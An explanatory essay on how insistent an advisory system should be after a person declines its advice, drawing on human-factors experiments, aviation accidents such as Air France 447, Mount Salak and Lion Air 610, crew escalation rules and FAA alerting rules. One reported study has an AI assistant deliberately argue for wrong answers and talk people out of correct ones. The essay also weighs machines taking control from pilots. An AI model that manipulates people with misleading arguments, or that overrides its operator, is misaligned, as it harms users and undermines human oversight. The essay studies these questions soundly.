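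The experiment by Dorneich and colleagues supports the narrower claim that overloaded people do their main tasks better when a system holds back less important messages. Unlike the 2004 experiment, it did not vary the system's reliability or make the system rude. The results also suggest a good reason for a second prompt. If an assistant moves a diversion recommendation to a side screen during a busy descent, the captain may not have read it, so showing it again once she has time is not pressing her to reverse a decision.

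A system can also give too little warning about something urgent. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after a frayed cable cut off its satellite navigation signal. The autopilot kept steering by an estimated position, without correcting for wind and tide, and the display did little to draw attention to the lost signal. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed poor training and the crew's overreliance on the automation. Parasuraman and Miller add that the crew would have expected a human navigator to tell them about the loss, so they took the system's silence to mean that all was well.

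### Scolding after a mistake

Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, tested whether the 2004 result held with far more people and in less critical work. His thesis analyses data from 204 Clemson University students who took part online. Some matched taxis with the nearest customers, and the others matched friendly units with the nearest enemy units on a battlefield. The two tasks differed only in their story. An aid listed the possible pairs, either in random order or ranked from best to worst, and was right 60% or 80% of the time.

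Guyton also changed the form of rudeness. His aid showed a message after each answer instead of interrupting participants. In the polite version, the message praised correct answers and responded to wrong ones with an apology and encouragement. In the rude version, it merely confirmed correct answers and used red text to blame participants for wrong ones, for instance by pointing out that they had cost the company a fare.

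The rude messages did not lower performance. In the taxi task, participants who received rude messages were right in 68.9% of trials, compared with 64.3% for those who received polite messages. In the battlefield task, accuracy did not differ, but the rude messages made the work feel more demanding. Overall trust in the aid was about the same for both groups.

Guyton suggests that the rude messages may have kept participants alert or made the task seem more important. They were also shorter, and so perhaps clearer. The published version of the research, catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, reports that rudeness made people rely more on the aid and increased their automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's answer in place of their own judgement. Deferring to the aid improved their performance when it was most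 capable, which was when it ranked the options and was right 80% of the time.

The thesis also reports how confident participants were that they could manage without the aid. Those who received rude messages averaged 62.8 out of 100, compared with 66.7 for the others. People may therefore rely on a system that scolds them partly because they come to doubt themselves. This works well enough while the system is mostly right, but if its advice were poor, the same habit would presumably lead them to repeat its mistakes.

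These differences are small, and the thesis appears to count each participant's four blocks of trials as separate observations, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Guyton also acknowledges that feedback after a decision is probably a much weaker influence than an instruction before it, so his results contradict the 2004 experiment less than they first seem to. A rude comment after a decision may upset people, but it does not distract them while they are deciding. For the captain, this suggests that the timing of a second recommendation matters more than its tone, although no experiment here compared the two directly.

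### When extra information helps

A message that adds a reason might change a person's mind, unlike bare repetition. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an AI assistant that explained itself only when the user's trust was low. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some answered school science questions, while others were doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

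The researchers looked at cases where the participant and the AI at first disagreed. Without explanations from the AI, doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. An operator might similarly dismiss real alerts after too many false ones.

In the version that adapted to trust, when participants rated their trust at 4 or lower, the AI's next answer came with an explanation of three or four sentences. At these moments, participants rejected correct advice 13% to 31% less often, depending on the task, and their final answers became 10% to 19% more accurate. The explanations could also have led people to accept wrong advice, because a language model had written a plausible case for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. But mistakes of both kinds combined fell by 9% to 38%.

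When the AI explained every answer, the benefits were smaller or disappeared, and the doctors' decisions became less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing any of them.

In another version, when participants' trust was low, they saw a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, and then the answer appeared. This did not make them noticeably better at judging the advice, which is some evidence that the content of the explanations mattered, not just the sense that the system was making an effort. But the comparison is imperfect, because participants who received an explanation had to wait 15 seconds after seeing the advice, which gave them time to think about it. A forced pause at that point did help people whose trust was too high.

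The study supports giving a doubtful user more evidence, but it does not show that asking again works. Participants received the explanation with the AI's first advice on each problem, after choosing their own answer but before rejecting the advice. A captain who has already declined a diversion may resent an explanation that would have interested her two minutes earlier. Or she may accept it if it answers her objection, for instance by showing that the controller's report of lifting fog is older than the latest measurement.

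A working assistant would also have to know when trust was low. In the experiments, users reported their trust after every problem, which few pilots would tolerate. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from past interactions, using clues such as how often the AI had recently been right. All five of their methods identified moments of low trust poorly, scoring 0.5 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect. Having the assistant offer its reasons on request, or ask the captain why she declined, would probably be more practical.

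### Learning to discount bad advice

Extra reasons for a wrong recommendation do harm unless people learn to discount an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people do learn this, but only if someone tells them the correct answers.

Participants in the experiments first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant based on a large language model. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether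 the participant switched.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth conversation, 95% switched to the assistant's answer when the assistant had always been right, and 61% did when it had always been wrong. The 61% is less alarming because each participant's fifth question was one they had been unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

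In the second experiment, participants did not learn the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no difference to their decisions. They switched 90% of the time if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. Yet afterwards they rated the assistant that had always been wrong as incorrect more often than the one that had always been right.

In the third experiment, a harder test, Jones and colleagues randomly decided which of 420 students would learn the correct answers. The fifth question was now the one each student had been most confidently right about, so every student who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Some students received only a one-line hint that stated the assistant's answer without reasons.

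| Assistant's record and form of advice | Switched, if told the correct answers earlier | Switched, if not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right, one-line hint | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong, one-line hint | 6% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of an assistant that had always been wrong. Those who did not learn them switched answers slightly more often for the assistant with the bad record, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Trusting a good record also has risks, as the first row shows. Two-thirds of the students who knew the assistant had been right four times abandoned a correct answer when it was wrong the fifth time.

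These results help explain how people can develop alert fatigue with alarms but still trust an AI too much. An operator who checks a gauge after each alarm soon finds out how many are false, but someone who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject often has no way to check the answer. A captain whose AI assistant urges her to divert would be somewhere in between. She learns something about the assistant if she declines and lands in clear weather. But if she diverts, she may never find out whether the original airport would have been safe, so the more often she gives way, the less she would learn about when to trust the assistant.

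People in the experiments also mostly started with high trust, which fell when they saw mistakes. In a fourth experiment, which compared the AI with human advisers, participants accepted the AI's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which they disagreed with it, before it had any track record. A crew new to an assistant might likewise give its early recommendations more weight than they deserve.

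### Does persistence itself make people give way?

In the third experiment, 42% of students switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But a conversation adds arguments as well as more messages, so the difference does not show that persistence alone changes minds. Many of the arguments were false or misleading because the assistant had to defend wrong answers. An explanation can therefore persuade people even when it is false, so it is important that they can check it.

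Longer conversations did not persuade more people. In the second experiment, they were associated with slightly fewer switches, and in the third and fourth, length made no clear difference. This is only weak evidence that persistence by itself doesn't matter, because participants could end a conversation once they had received two messages. Someone who was quickly convinced might stop there, while a stubborn participant kept arguing, and this would hide any effect of persistence.

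Confident people were somewhat harder to persuade, mainly when they were right. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimated that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the correct one, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. This makes the self-doubt in the Clemson study more worrying. If pressure from a system lowers people's confidence, it may also make them easier to talk out of a correct decision. None of these studies tested that whole sequence, so it remains a hypothesis.

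The researchers measured each part separately. Impatient advice worsened diagnosis and lowered trust, rude feedback increased reliance, and arguments led people to abandon correct answers. We can only infer that a captain would react the same way to a recommendation that came back after she refused it. The inference is fairly safe for annoyance and lost trust, because the impatient aid in the 2004 experiment was much like a nagging assistant. It is much less safe to infer that she would give in out of weariness, since none of the experiments made refusing a recommendation progressively more tiresome. The experiments were also short, and most participants were students or paid volunteers with nothing serious at stake.

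A direct test would be fairly simple to design. After pilots in a simulator declined a recommendation, they could receive nothing more, the same message again, or the same message with new evidence. Some recommendations would have to be wrong, so that researchers could count how often repetition corrected a pilot's mistake and how often it caused one.

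## Why some safety systems escalate when ignored

The stakes are higher in aircraft, where crews have died because they did not act on a correct warning. Three accidents support the use of persistent warnings, but the crews failed to comply for different reasons, and louder or more frequent warnings would not have helped every crew.

### Air France 447: a warning that nobody mentioned

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand while the captain rested. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

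According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, a very brief stall warning sounded soon after Air France 447's autopilot disconnected. The main warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" together with a cricket sound, began 46 seconds after the disconnection and continued without a break for 54 seconds. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but neither mentioned the warning, and the pilot flying kept raising the nose. The warning sounded more than 70 times in all, according to AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012).

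The investigators could not establish why the crew did not act on the alert. The copilots may not have heard it. Another alert, the C-chord, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and the pilots were struggling to control the aircraft and make sense of a stream of failure messages.

They may also have heard the warning and not believed it. The first brief warning could have seemed like a false alarm. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, was indicating a nose-up attitude at the time, which contradicted the warning. BEA also compared 17 similar events and found that the crews noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with the situation.

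The pilot flying may instead have misunderstood what was happening. He selected full thrust soon after the warning began, and the investigators think he probably did so because he heard it. But 51 seconds into the warning he said he had the impression that they had speed, then reduced the engines to idle, which suits an aircraft that is flying too fast. There is no sign that either copilot recognised the stall and decided against the recovery manoeuvre.

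The warning's design made matters worse. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) as invalid, and the stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again. To a pilot who did not know the reason, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the problem and raising it would have seemed to fix it.

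This supports the guidance that a time-critical warning should continue as long as the danger lasts. BEA suggested that a permanently active stall warning might be useful when airspeed measurements fail. But persistence was not enough in the same accident, where 54 seconds of continuous warning had already failed to produce the right response. The investigators proposed adding a visual signal because the speed limits were missing from the display and only the sound clearly indicated a stall.

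Training was part of the problem too. The copilots had practised approaches to a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared the response, so they had not had to recognise a stall warning that took them by surprise.

### Why people may not hear an alarm

A person who is concentrating on something else can fail to notice a clearly audible sound. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness. In the cry wolf effect, by contrast, the person hears the alarm but judges it unreliable.

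The BEA reviewed research that helps explain why pilots may not respond to an alarm. Attending to an alarm takes mental effort, and under a heavy workload the current task already uses that effort. People also tend to favour what they see when it conflicts with what they hear. Because flying depends heavily on vision, pilots are less likely to heed a rare sound that contradicts their instruments. One study the investigators cite measured electrical activity in the brain during a piloting task. It appeared to confirm that people under a high workload favour visual information and fail to heed critical sounds.

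If so, more sound is a poor remedy, especially since it makes conversation between the crew harder. A vibration in the seat or the controls doesn't compete with other sounds, and a pilot can feel it while looking at the instruments. For much the same reason, many airliners shake the control column when the plane is close to stalling.

Flight 447 is a reason not to expect too much of vibration warnings. The stalled A330 shook strongly, an effect called buffet, so the pilots had a physical cue as well as the voice warning, but they mentioned neither. The pilot flying may have taken the buffet for a sign of excessive speed. Some of the copilots' training material linked buffet to both stalls and excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. An overloaded pilot may well notice a vibration but miss a sound, yet the pilot still has to know what the vibration means. It would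 help if each vibration had a single meaning and crews practised responding to it without advance notice.

### Mount Salak: a warning judged false

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet took off from Jakarta on a demonstration flight for potential customers. The captain heard the terrain warning and switched it off before the aircraft hit a ridge of Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board.

The warning system compared the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (NTSC) traces the last 38 seconds almost second by second.

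| Time after first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A voice warns of terrain ahead and tells the crew to pull up |
| 2 to 8 seconds | The voice says "Avoid terrain" six times, and the copilot asks what it is |
| 10 seconds | The captain switches the system off |
| 11 seconds | He suggests that the database may be the cause |
| 24 seconds | Last moment at which the crew could have avoided the mountain |
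| 31 seconds | A different system warns that the landing gear is not down |
| 38 seconds | Impact |

The captain had more than 10,000 flight hours, had supervised the certification tests of this terrain system and had taken part in nine of its test flights. But he had reason to think the land was flat. A few minutes earlier, as the aircraft headed towards the coast, he had shown the terrain display to a guest in the cockpit. It showed no mountains, and the guest agreed that the land was flat. The crew's charts contained little terrain information, and there was cloud around the mountain. A controller had also cleared them to descend to 6,000 feet, below the sector's minimum safe altitude of 6,900 feet, because he believed the aircraft was military.

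The change from "pull up" to "avoid terrain" meant that climbing straight ahead might no longer be enough and that the crew might also have to turn. In a simulator reconstruction, the system also gave evidence for the command by automatically switching the navigation displays to a terrain map, which showed a red block between one and three nautical miles away.

However, that evidence could not rule out the captain's explanation. The voice and the map both relied on the terrain database, so a serious database error could have produced the same warnings and the same red block as a real mountain. Repeating the same message six times did not help distinguish between the two. A source independent of the database might have. Jakarta's radar system could alert controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but it had no terrain data for the area around Mount Salak. The landing gear warning was correct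 and used the aircraft's measured height above the ground instead of the database, but it came only seven seconds before impact and concerned the landing gear, not the mountain.

The captain should have climbed, even if he thought a fault was much more likely than a mountain. He could have checked the database afterwards. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, Horvitz's threshold for climbing is about a 0.01% chance of a real mountain. A captain who was 99% sure that the database was wrong would still have put that chance at 1%, which is 100 times the threshold.

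Of the three accidents, this one makes the strongest case for insistence, because the crew had little to lose by complying, the danger was immediate and a crash was irreversible. The system's manual required immediate action on a red warning, but it also let pilots switch off the forward-looking function if they doubted its reliability, even if they had not yet reached a safe altitude. After the captain switched the system off, the crew had another 14 seconds to save the aircraft, and they spent that time in silence.

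### Garuda 200: a captain intent on landing

On 7 March 2007, a Garuda Indonesia Boeing 737 approached Yogyakarta much too high and too fast. *High, Hot and Fixated* (Lacagnina, 2008) summarises the Indonesian investigation. The ground-proximity system gave 15 alerts and warnings, and the copilot called twice for a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). The captain landed at 221 knots, although the proper speed at the start of the runway was 134. The aircraft ran off the end and caught fire, and 21 of the 140 people on board died.

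The captain told investigators that he had not gone around because he was "focused on landing the aircraft". The investigators concluded that he either did not hear the warnings or disregarded them, and they described his attention as "fixated or channelized" (quoted in Aircrew Buzz, 2007). He had twice expressed concern about the flight path, so he knew that something was wrong, but there is no evidence that he considered a go-around and rejected it. When the copilot called for a go-around just above the ground, the captain asked whether the landing checklist was complete. A system that accepted any response as an acknowledgement would have counted that question as an acknowledgement of the call.

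Other captains have noticed the warnings and continued. According to a summary of NTSC's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report, B733 runway excursion, Yogyakarta, Indonesia, 20 Dec 2011* (2013), another captain "noticed" several commands to pull up before he overran the same runway. At Wamena in 2016, a captain ignored his first officer's suggestion to go around because he was confident, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B733 (PK-YSY) Wamena Papua Indonesia, 13 Sept 2016* (2020) (KNKT is the same committee's Indonesian abbreviation). His decision comes closest of all these cases to a considered refusal, but he was wrong, and the landing was so hard that the main landing gear collapsed.

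These accidents show that a captain's confidence is weak evidence that a warning is false, especially when the workload is high and the captain has already committed to a plan. They cannot show how often captains are right to continue despite a warning, because accident reports don't cover uneventful landings.

### How human crews escalate

Airlines have long faced a similar problem in human crews, when a junior pilot sees a danger that the captain does not. Many teach graded assertiveness, a way of raising an objection in steps. On a fast approach, a copilot might first hint that the speed looks high, then ask whether the captain intends to continue. If that fails, the copilot says that the aircraft is 40 knots too fast and should go around. The next step is a direct instruction to go around, and the last is to take control.

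Ideally, each step adds information as well as force. A hint is easy to miss or mistake for small talk, but a statement with a number gives the captain something to check. On the Garuda flight, the copilot did not make such a statement. The captain told him to extend the flaps to 15 degrees and repeated the instruction three times. The copilot didn't extend them because the aircraft was flying too fast for that setting, but he didn't tell the captain why. He later extended the flaps to 5 degrees and announced it, again without explaining why, and the captain asked for 15 once more.

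Before the copilot began to challenge the captain, the captain had repeated an instruction without adding new information, and the copilot had refused it without explaining why. Lacagnina notes that the tone between the two pilots changed during this exchange. The copilot was right about the flaps, but by not giving his reason he withheld the clearest evidence that they could not land safely. An assistant that refuses an instruction should therefore explain why.

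Crews can also wait too long to challenge. If they start only when the danger is obvious, they may have no time to escalate. At about four nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was already 1,262 feet above the correct path, but the copilot did not call for a go-around until it was about 153 feet above the ground. Near the runway it was descending at about 1,400 feet a minute, which covers 153 feet in less than seven seconds. That left hardly any time for a second challenge, let alone for taking control.

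The two-challenge rule addresses the hesitation. If the flying pilot does not respond properly to two challenges, the other pilot assumes incapacitation and takes over. The second challenge is useful even if it contains nothing new, because it tests whether the pilot simply missed the first. Someone who fails to answer twice is more likely to be ill or overwhelmed. If a captain replies that she has seen the speed and explains why it is safe, the other pilot can no longer assume she is incapacitated.

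Garuda's operations manual went further by requiring the monitoring pilot to take control and go around if the captain did not respond appropriately to an unstable approach. This covers a captain who understands the challenge and continues anyway. The copilot did not take control, and the investigators listed this among the causes of the accident, but they found no record that he had been trained to do it. He had about 1,500 flight hours and the captain had more than 13,000, so the rule would have been hard for him to follow. After the accident, Garuda repeated the rule and promised not to discipline pilots for going around from an unsafe approach.

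Taking control can fail in other ways. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the pilot flying said he had no control of the aircraft. The other copilot announced he was taking over and did so, but the first pilot took control back immediately. The investigators could not explain why. Even a justified takeover achieves little if the pilots do not agree on who is flying, or if the one who takes over does not understand the problem either.

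### What gives anyone the right to take control?

The Garuda rule is defensible partly because the airline had decided in advance when a copilot must act, so the copilot did not have to win an argument near the ground. The trigger was an unstable approach, which both pilots can check against known limits, rather than the copilot's general opinion of the captain's flying. A copilot who takes over needlessly does little harm, because a go-around uses extra time and fuel but leaves the crew free to land later. The copilot is also a trained pilot who shares the danger and can answer for the decision.

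Some of this transfers easily to a machine. Designers can fix the trigger in advance, and the captain's seniority would not delay a computer. At Mount Salak, an automatic escape manoeuvre in the first 24 seconds might have saved everyone on board. The sensors and the database were correct, and the crew had no good reason to continue towards the ridge. The system would still have had to choose a manoeuvre, since its message indicated that a climb alone might not be enough.

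The copilot's independent judgement transfers less well to a machine. A copilot can look out of the window, compare instruments and ask the captain what is going on. A machine that acts on the same data as its warning will act wrongly whenever the warning is wrong. This happened in the 737 MAX accidents, where software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Such a system needs better evidence to take control than to issue a warning, preferably from an independent source.

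That evidence was missing on Air France 447. In normal operation, the A330's flight computers prevent the pilots from increasing the angle of attack too far. When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the computers rejected them and that protection was lost. This was a reasonable response to unreliable data, but it left two surprised copilots with a warning instead of automatic protection, just when flying had become much harder. Designers can't count on the machine's last step to cover every failure of the earlier ones, because the same fault may disable both.

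Unlike a warning system, a copilot can also often see whether a captain who has not responded is slumped in the seat, busy or calmly shaking her head. The reason for not responding matters little if only seconds remain and the safe action carries little risk. With more time, a system that treats a refusal as incapacitation would be overriding the person it was supposed to advise.

### Drivers who stop paying attention

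Modern cars routinely escalate requests that the driver ignores. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver must take over on request. If the driver does not respond, the system intensifies the request. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows down and stops, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver can end the sequence by taking control.

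Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the car helps with steering and speed but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. The system monitors whether the driver is engaged and, if not, prompts them to look at the road or hold the wheel, for example. If the driver does not respond, the system escalates its warnings. A driver who repeatedly disengages can lose access to the assistance.

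Both ladders are meant to check that someone is ready to control the car, not to settle a disagreement about where to drive. A driver can usually show this in a moment by looking up and taking the wheel, and gives up nothing by doing so. If they don't respond after several increasingly noticeable prompts, it is fairly safe to infer that they are asleep, ill or badly distracted. Stopping is then easier to justify than continuing without a responsive driver, although a stationary car can be a hazard too.

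Locking out the assistance is different, because the driver may be alert. It works more like a penalty or a condition of use. It takes away help that the driver has misused but leaves the driver in charge of the car, which is a much smaller intrusion than overruling the driver's choice of route.

The captain who declines a diversion has already shown the attention that these systems check for. Escalating as though she were asleep would ignore that. An aircraft in flight also cannot pull over and wait, so an assistant that acted on its own would have to choose a destination for her, which is the decision they disagree about.

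## Silencing alerts and overriding automatic actions in aircraft

The FAA's certification rule 14 CFR 25.1322 requires manufacturers to give crews a way to silence alerts, but limits how easy it may be to use. Automatic systems that move the controls can be harder to override. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pulling back on the control column did not stop one such system, and switches on the control wheel paused it for only about five seconds after each use.

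### Acknowledging an alert

Under the FAA rule, crews must be able to acknowledge each warning or caution and then suppress the sound, light or vibration that draws attention to it. Typically, a pilot presses a lighted switch, which stops the bell but leaves the written message on the display. Once the crew know about the problem, the bell only distracts them from dealing with it.

Silencing one alert must not silence the next, so the system should reset itself after a pilot cancels an alert. A crew that silences the bell for a fire in one engine will still hear it if the other engine catches fire. Under the FAA circular on the rule, designs may also let crews clear a message from the display while the fault lasts, because this makes new messages easier to notice. The crew should then be able to call the message back, and either the display or their normal procedures should indicate that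 it is stored.

Crews cannot silence every alert this way, because some have to be continuous. The circular treats sounds differently depending on what the crew need them for.

| What the sound does | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, and the crew cannot cancel it | The crew need to know continuously that the condition still exists | Stall warning |
| Repeats until the crew cancel it | The crew must acknowledge the condition but need no continuous reminder | Fire bell |
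| Plays once and stops | The condition is less urgent | Any tone for an advisory |
| Gives a voice message without repeating it | Repetition would interfere with the crew's response | Windshear warning |

A stall warning belongs in the first group because the pilot needs to know from moment to moment whether the recovery is working. After a fire warning, the crew works through a checklist, which is easier with the bell silenced.

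The rule also requires an alert to disappear once the condition has ended. Airbus asked for exceptions, for instance when the data needed to assess the condition are missing. The FAA refused, explaining in its published reasons for the rule that an outdated alert clutters the display and may confuse the crew. It added that if an alert persists because the aircraft's systems cannot determine whether the condition has ended, the pilot should usually assume that it still exists.

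On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped when the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, although the aircraft was still stalled. Pilots need to know whether an alert has stopped because the danger has passed or because the system can no longer measure it. The aircraft, an A330, was designed before the rule, but the same problem could arise in any alerting system.

### Silencing an alert that has failed

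The rule separately requires that the crew have a way to suppress an alert if the alerting function fails and the resulting noise or flashing interferes with safe flight. Airbus and Embraer asked whether this covered the whole alert, and the FAA replied that it covered only the part that attracts attention, such as a continuous sound. A line of text is much easier to ignore than a siren, and it keeps a reminder in view in case the crew are wrong about the fault.

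The control must not be so readily available that a pilot could operate it by accident or by reflex. Pilots easily get into the habit of pressing the ordinary acknowledgement switch, much as clinicians who had overridden a reminder once usually overrode it again. If the same switch also disabled faulty warnings, a pilot might disable a true one without thinking. A separate, guarded switch would make this less likely. But the circular rules out pulling circuit breakers as the primary way to suppress a false alert. It gives no reason, though searching a panel of breakers would distract the pilot from the instruments, and pulling one may cut power to more than the alert.

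The display must also show clearly that the alert is suppressed. Otherwise, a crew that forgot about the suppression would be falsely reassured for the rest of the flight.

Crews can also inhibit some alerts before they sound. For example, if pilots plan to land with an unusual flap setting, the system may not detect that the choice is deliberate. The circular says pilots should be able to inhibit the landing configuration alert, with a clear indication for as long as it is inhibited. They can then make the decision in advance instead of having to dismiss the alert close to the ground.

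Manufacturers still have a duty to prevent unnecessary alerts. The European regulator EASA and the manufacturer Cessna objected that no design could prevent them completely. The FAA answered that it wanted preventive features to be part of the design process. A trade association worried that a duty to "minimize" the effects of false and nuisance alerts would become stricter over time, and the FAA confirmed that it would expect more as technology improved.

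Someone still has to decide whether the alert is faulty. A guarded switch might have delayed the captain at Mount Salak a little, but it would not have changed his belief that the terrain warning was false.

### A stall warning that would not stop

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had installed the sensor as a replacement the day before the flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), investigators traced the error to a refurbishment by a company called Xtra.

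The stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose wheel lifted off the runway. The NTSC's final report shows that it continued for most of the flight. Only the captain's side had a faulty sensor, but the two columns are mechanically linked, so the first officer also felt the false warning even though his own instruments were reliable.

The same fault also triggered messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a light for the system that simulates the feel of the controls. The crew had several symptoms to deal with, but no message identified the sensor. Boeing's certified design included such a message, "AOA DISAGREE", on every 737 MAX. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing had found the error after the aircraft entered service,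 but decided it was not a safety issue and planned to fix it in the next display software update.

The aircraft was still controllable during a false stall warning. The previous evening, another crew had flown it from Denpasar to Jakarta, about an hour and a half, with the stick shaker active throughout. Boeing's records list 27 events between 2001 and 2018 in which a 737's stick shaker activated during or shortly after take-off. The crew returned in 18 of them, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five. The outcome of the remaining event was unknown.

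During one of the flights that continued, the crew pulled the circuit breaker for the affected column about 40 minutes after take-off to stop the noise and let the stick shaker on the other side work normally. This was sensible because it preserved the warning from the good sensor, but they had to improvise with the method that the FAA circular describes as unsuitable. A purpose-built control could have done the same thing more quickly and shown that one side was off.

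### How MCAS repeated its action

The faulty sensor also activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a fixed control law that contains no AI. MCAS was meant to make the 737 MAX handle better at high angles of attack by reducing the nose's tendency to rise. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. On Lion Air 610, the sequence ran as follows:

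1. The faulty sensor indicated a dangerously high angle of attack.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilot pressed the trim switches, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
4. MCAS paused for five seconds after the pilot released the switches.
5. The sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

At one point, the captain trimmed nose up for six seconds. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed nose down again for about five seconds, until he interrupted it. In the last six and a half minutes, the flight recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

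MCAS reset after each pilot input, much as an alerting system resets when a pilot cancels an alert. The FAA circular calls for alerts to reset so that they can announce a later fault, but MCAS activated again on the same faulty reading. Each nose-up input ended one activation and began the countdown to the next. The repeated commands gave the crew no new evidence of a stall, since they were all based on one sensor.

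### Four ways to refuse

The pilots had several ways to oppose MCAS, but each had a drawback.

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the control column | Does not stop it | The pilot has to pull harder as the stabiliser moves |
| Press the trim switches | Stops and reverses it | It can start again after five seconds |
| Extend the flaps | Stops it while the flaps are out | The crew have to know about the connection |
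| Use the stabiliser cutout switches | Stops it completely | The pilots also lose their electric trim and have to turn a wheel by hand |

Pilots naturally pull back on the column when the nose drops. On earlier 737s, this also stopped any automatic trim in the opposite direction. MCAS had to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling up, so Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active. Pilots therefore lost their most instinctive way to override automatic trim, and neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

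Extending the flaps stopped MCAS, though perhaps only by luck. MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, as soon as the flaps were fully up. It ran for about ten seconds, until the captain called for the flaps to be extended again. Less than three minutes later the flaps were back up, and MCAS resumed in the same second. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of this second retraction, so the pilots may never have connected the flaps with the trim.

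The previous evening's crew had saved their flight with the cutout switches. Their captain gave control to his first officer, compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. A third pilot in the observer's seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain then used the cutout switches. When he turned the electric trim back on during the checklists, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off for good and the crew trimmed by hand.

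After landing, he reported the speed and altitude messages and the control feel light. He did not mention the stick shaker, the stabiliser problem or the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position when maintenance took over. The mechanics and the next crew therefore had no way of knowing that his crew had overridden an automatic system for most of the flight. The FAA rule requires a clear indication when an alert is suppressed during a flight, but there is just as much reason to keep a record of an override afterwards.

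### Why the captain coped and the first officer did not

For about five minutes, the captain of Lion Air 610 countered each automatic nose-down trim movement and usually returned the trim to above 5 units (higher numbers mean more nose-up trim). The designers had assumed that pilots would do this. If a pilot cancels each movement completely, the next one starts from a safe position, but partly cancelled movements add up.

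They added up after the captain asked the first officer to take control. The captain did not explain that he had been trimming constantly, and the first officer had been busy reading a checklist. The table begins when the first officer confirmed that he had control.

| Seconds after the handover | Nose-down trim by MCAS | First officer's nose-up trim | Trim after MCAS acted | Pull on the column |
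|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

The trim was at 5.4 units before the first of these four activations. Over the four, MCAS trimmed nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose up for only 10. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force (about 46 kilograms) but could not hold the nose up. MCAS activated once more before the recording ended, a minute after he took control.

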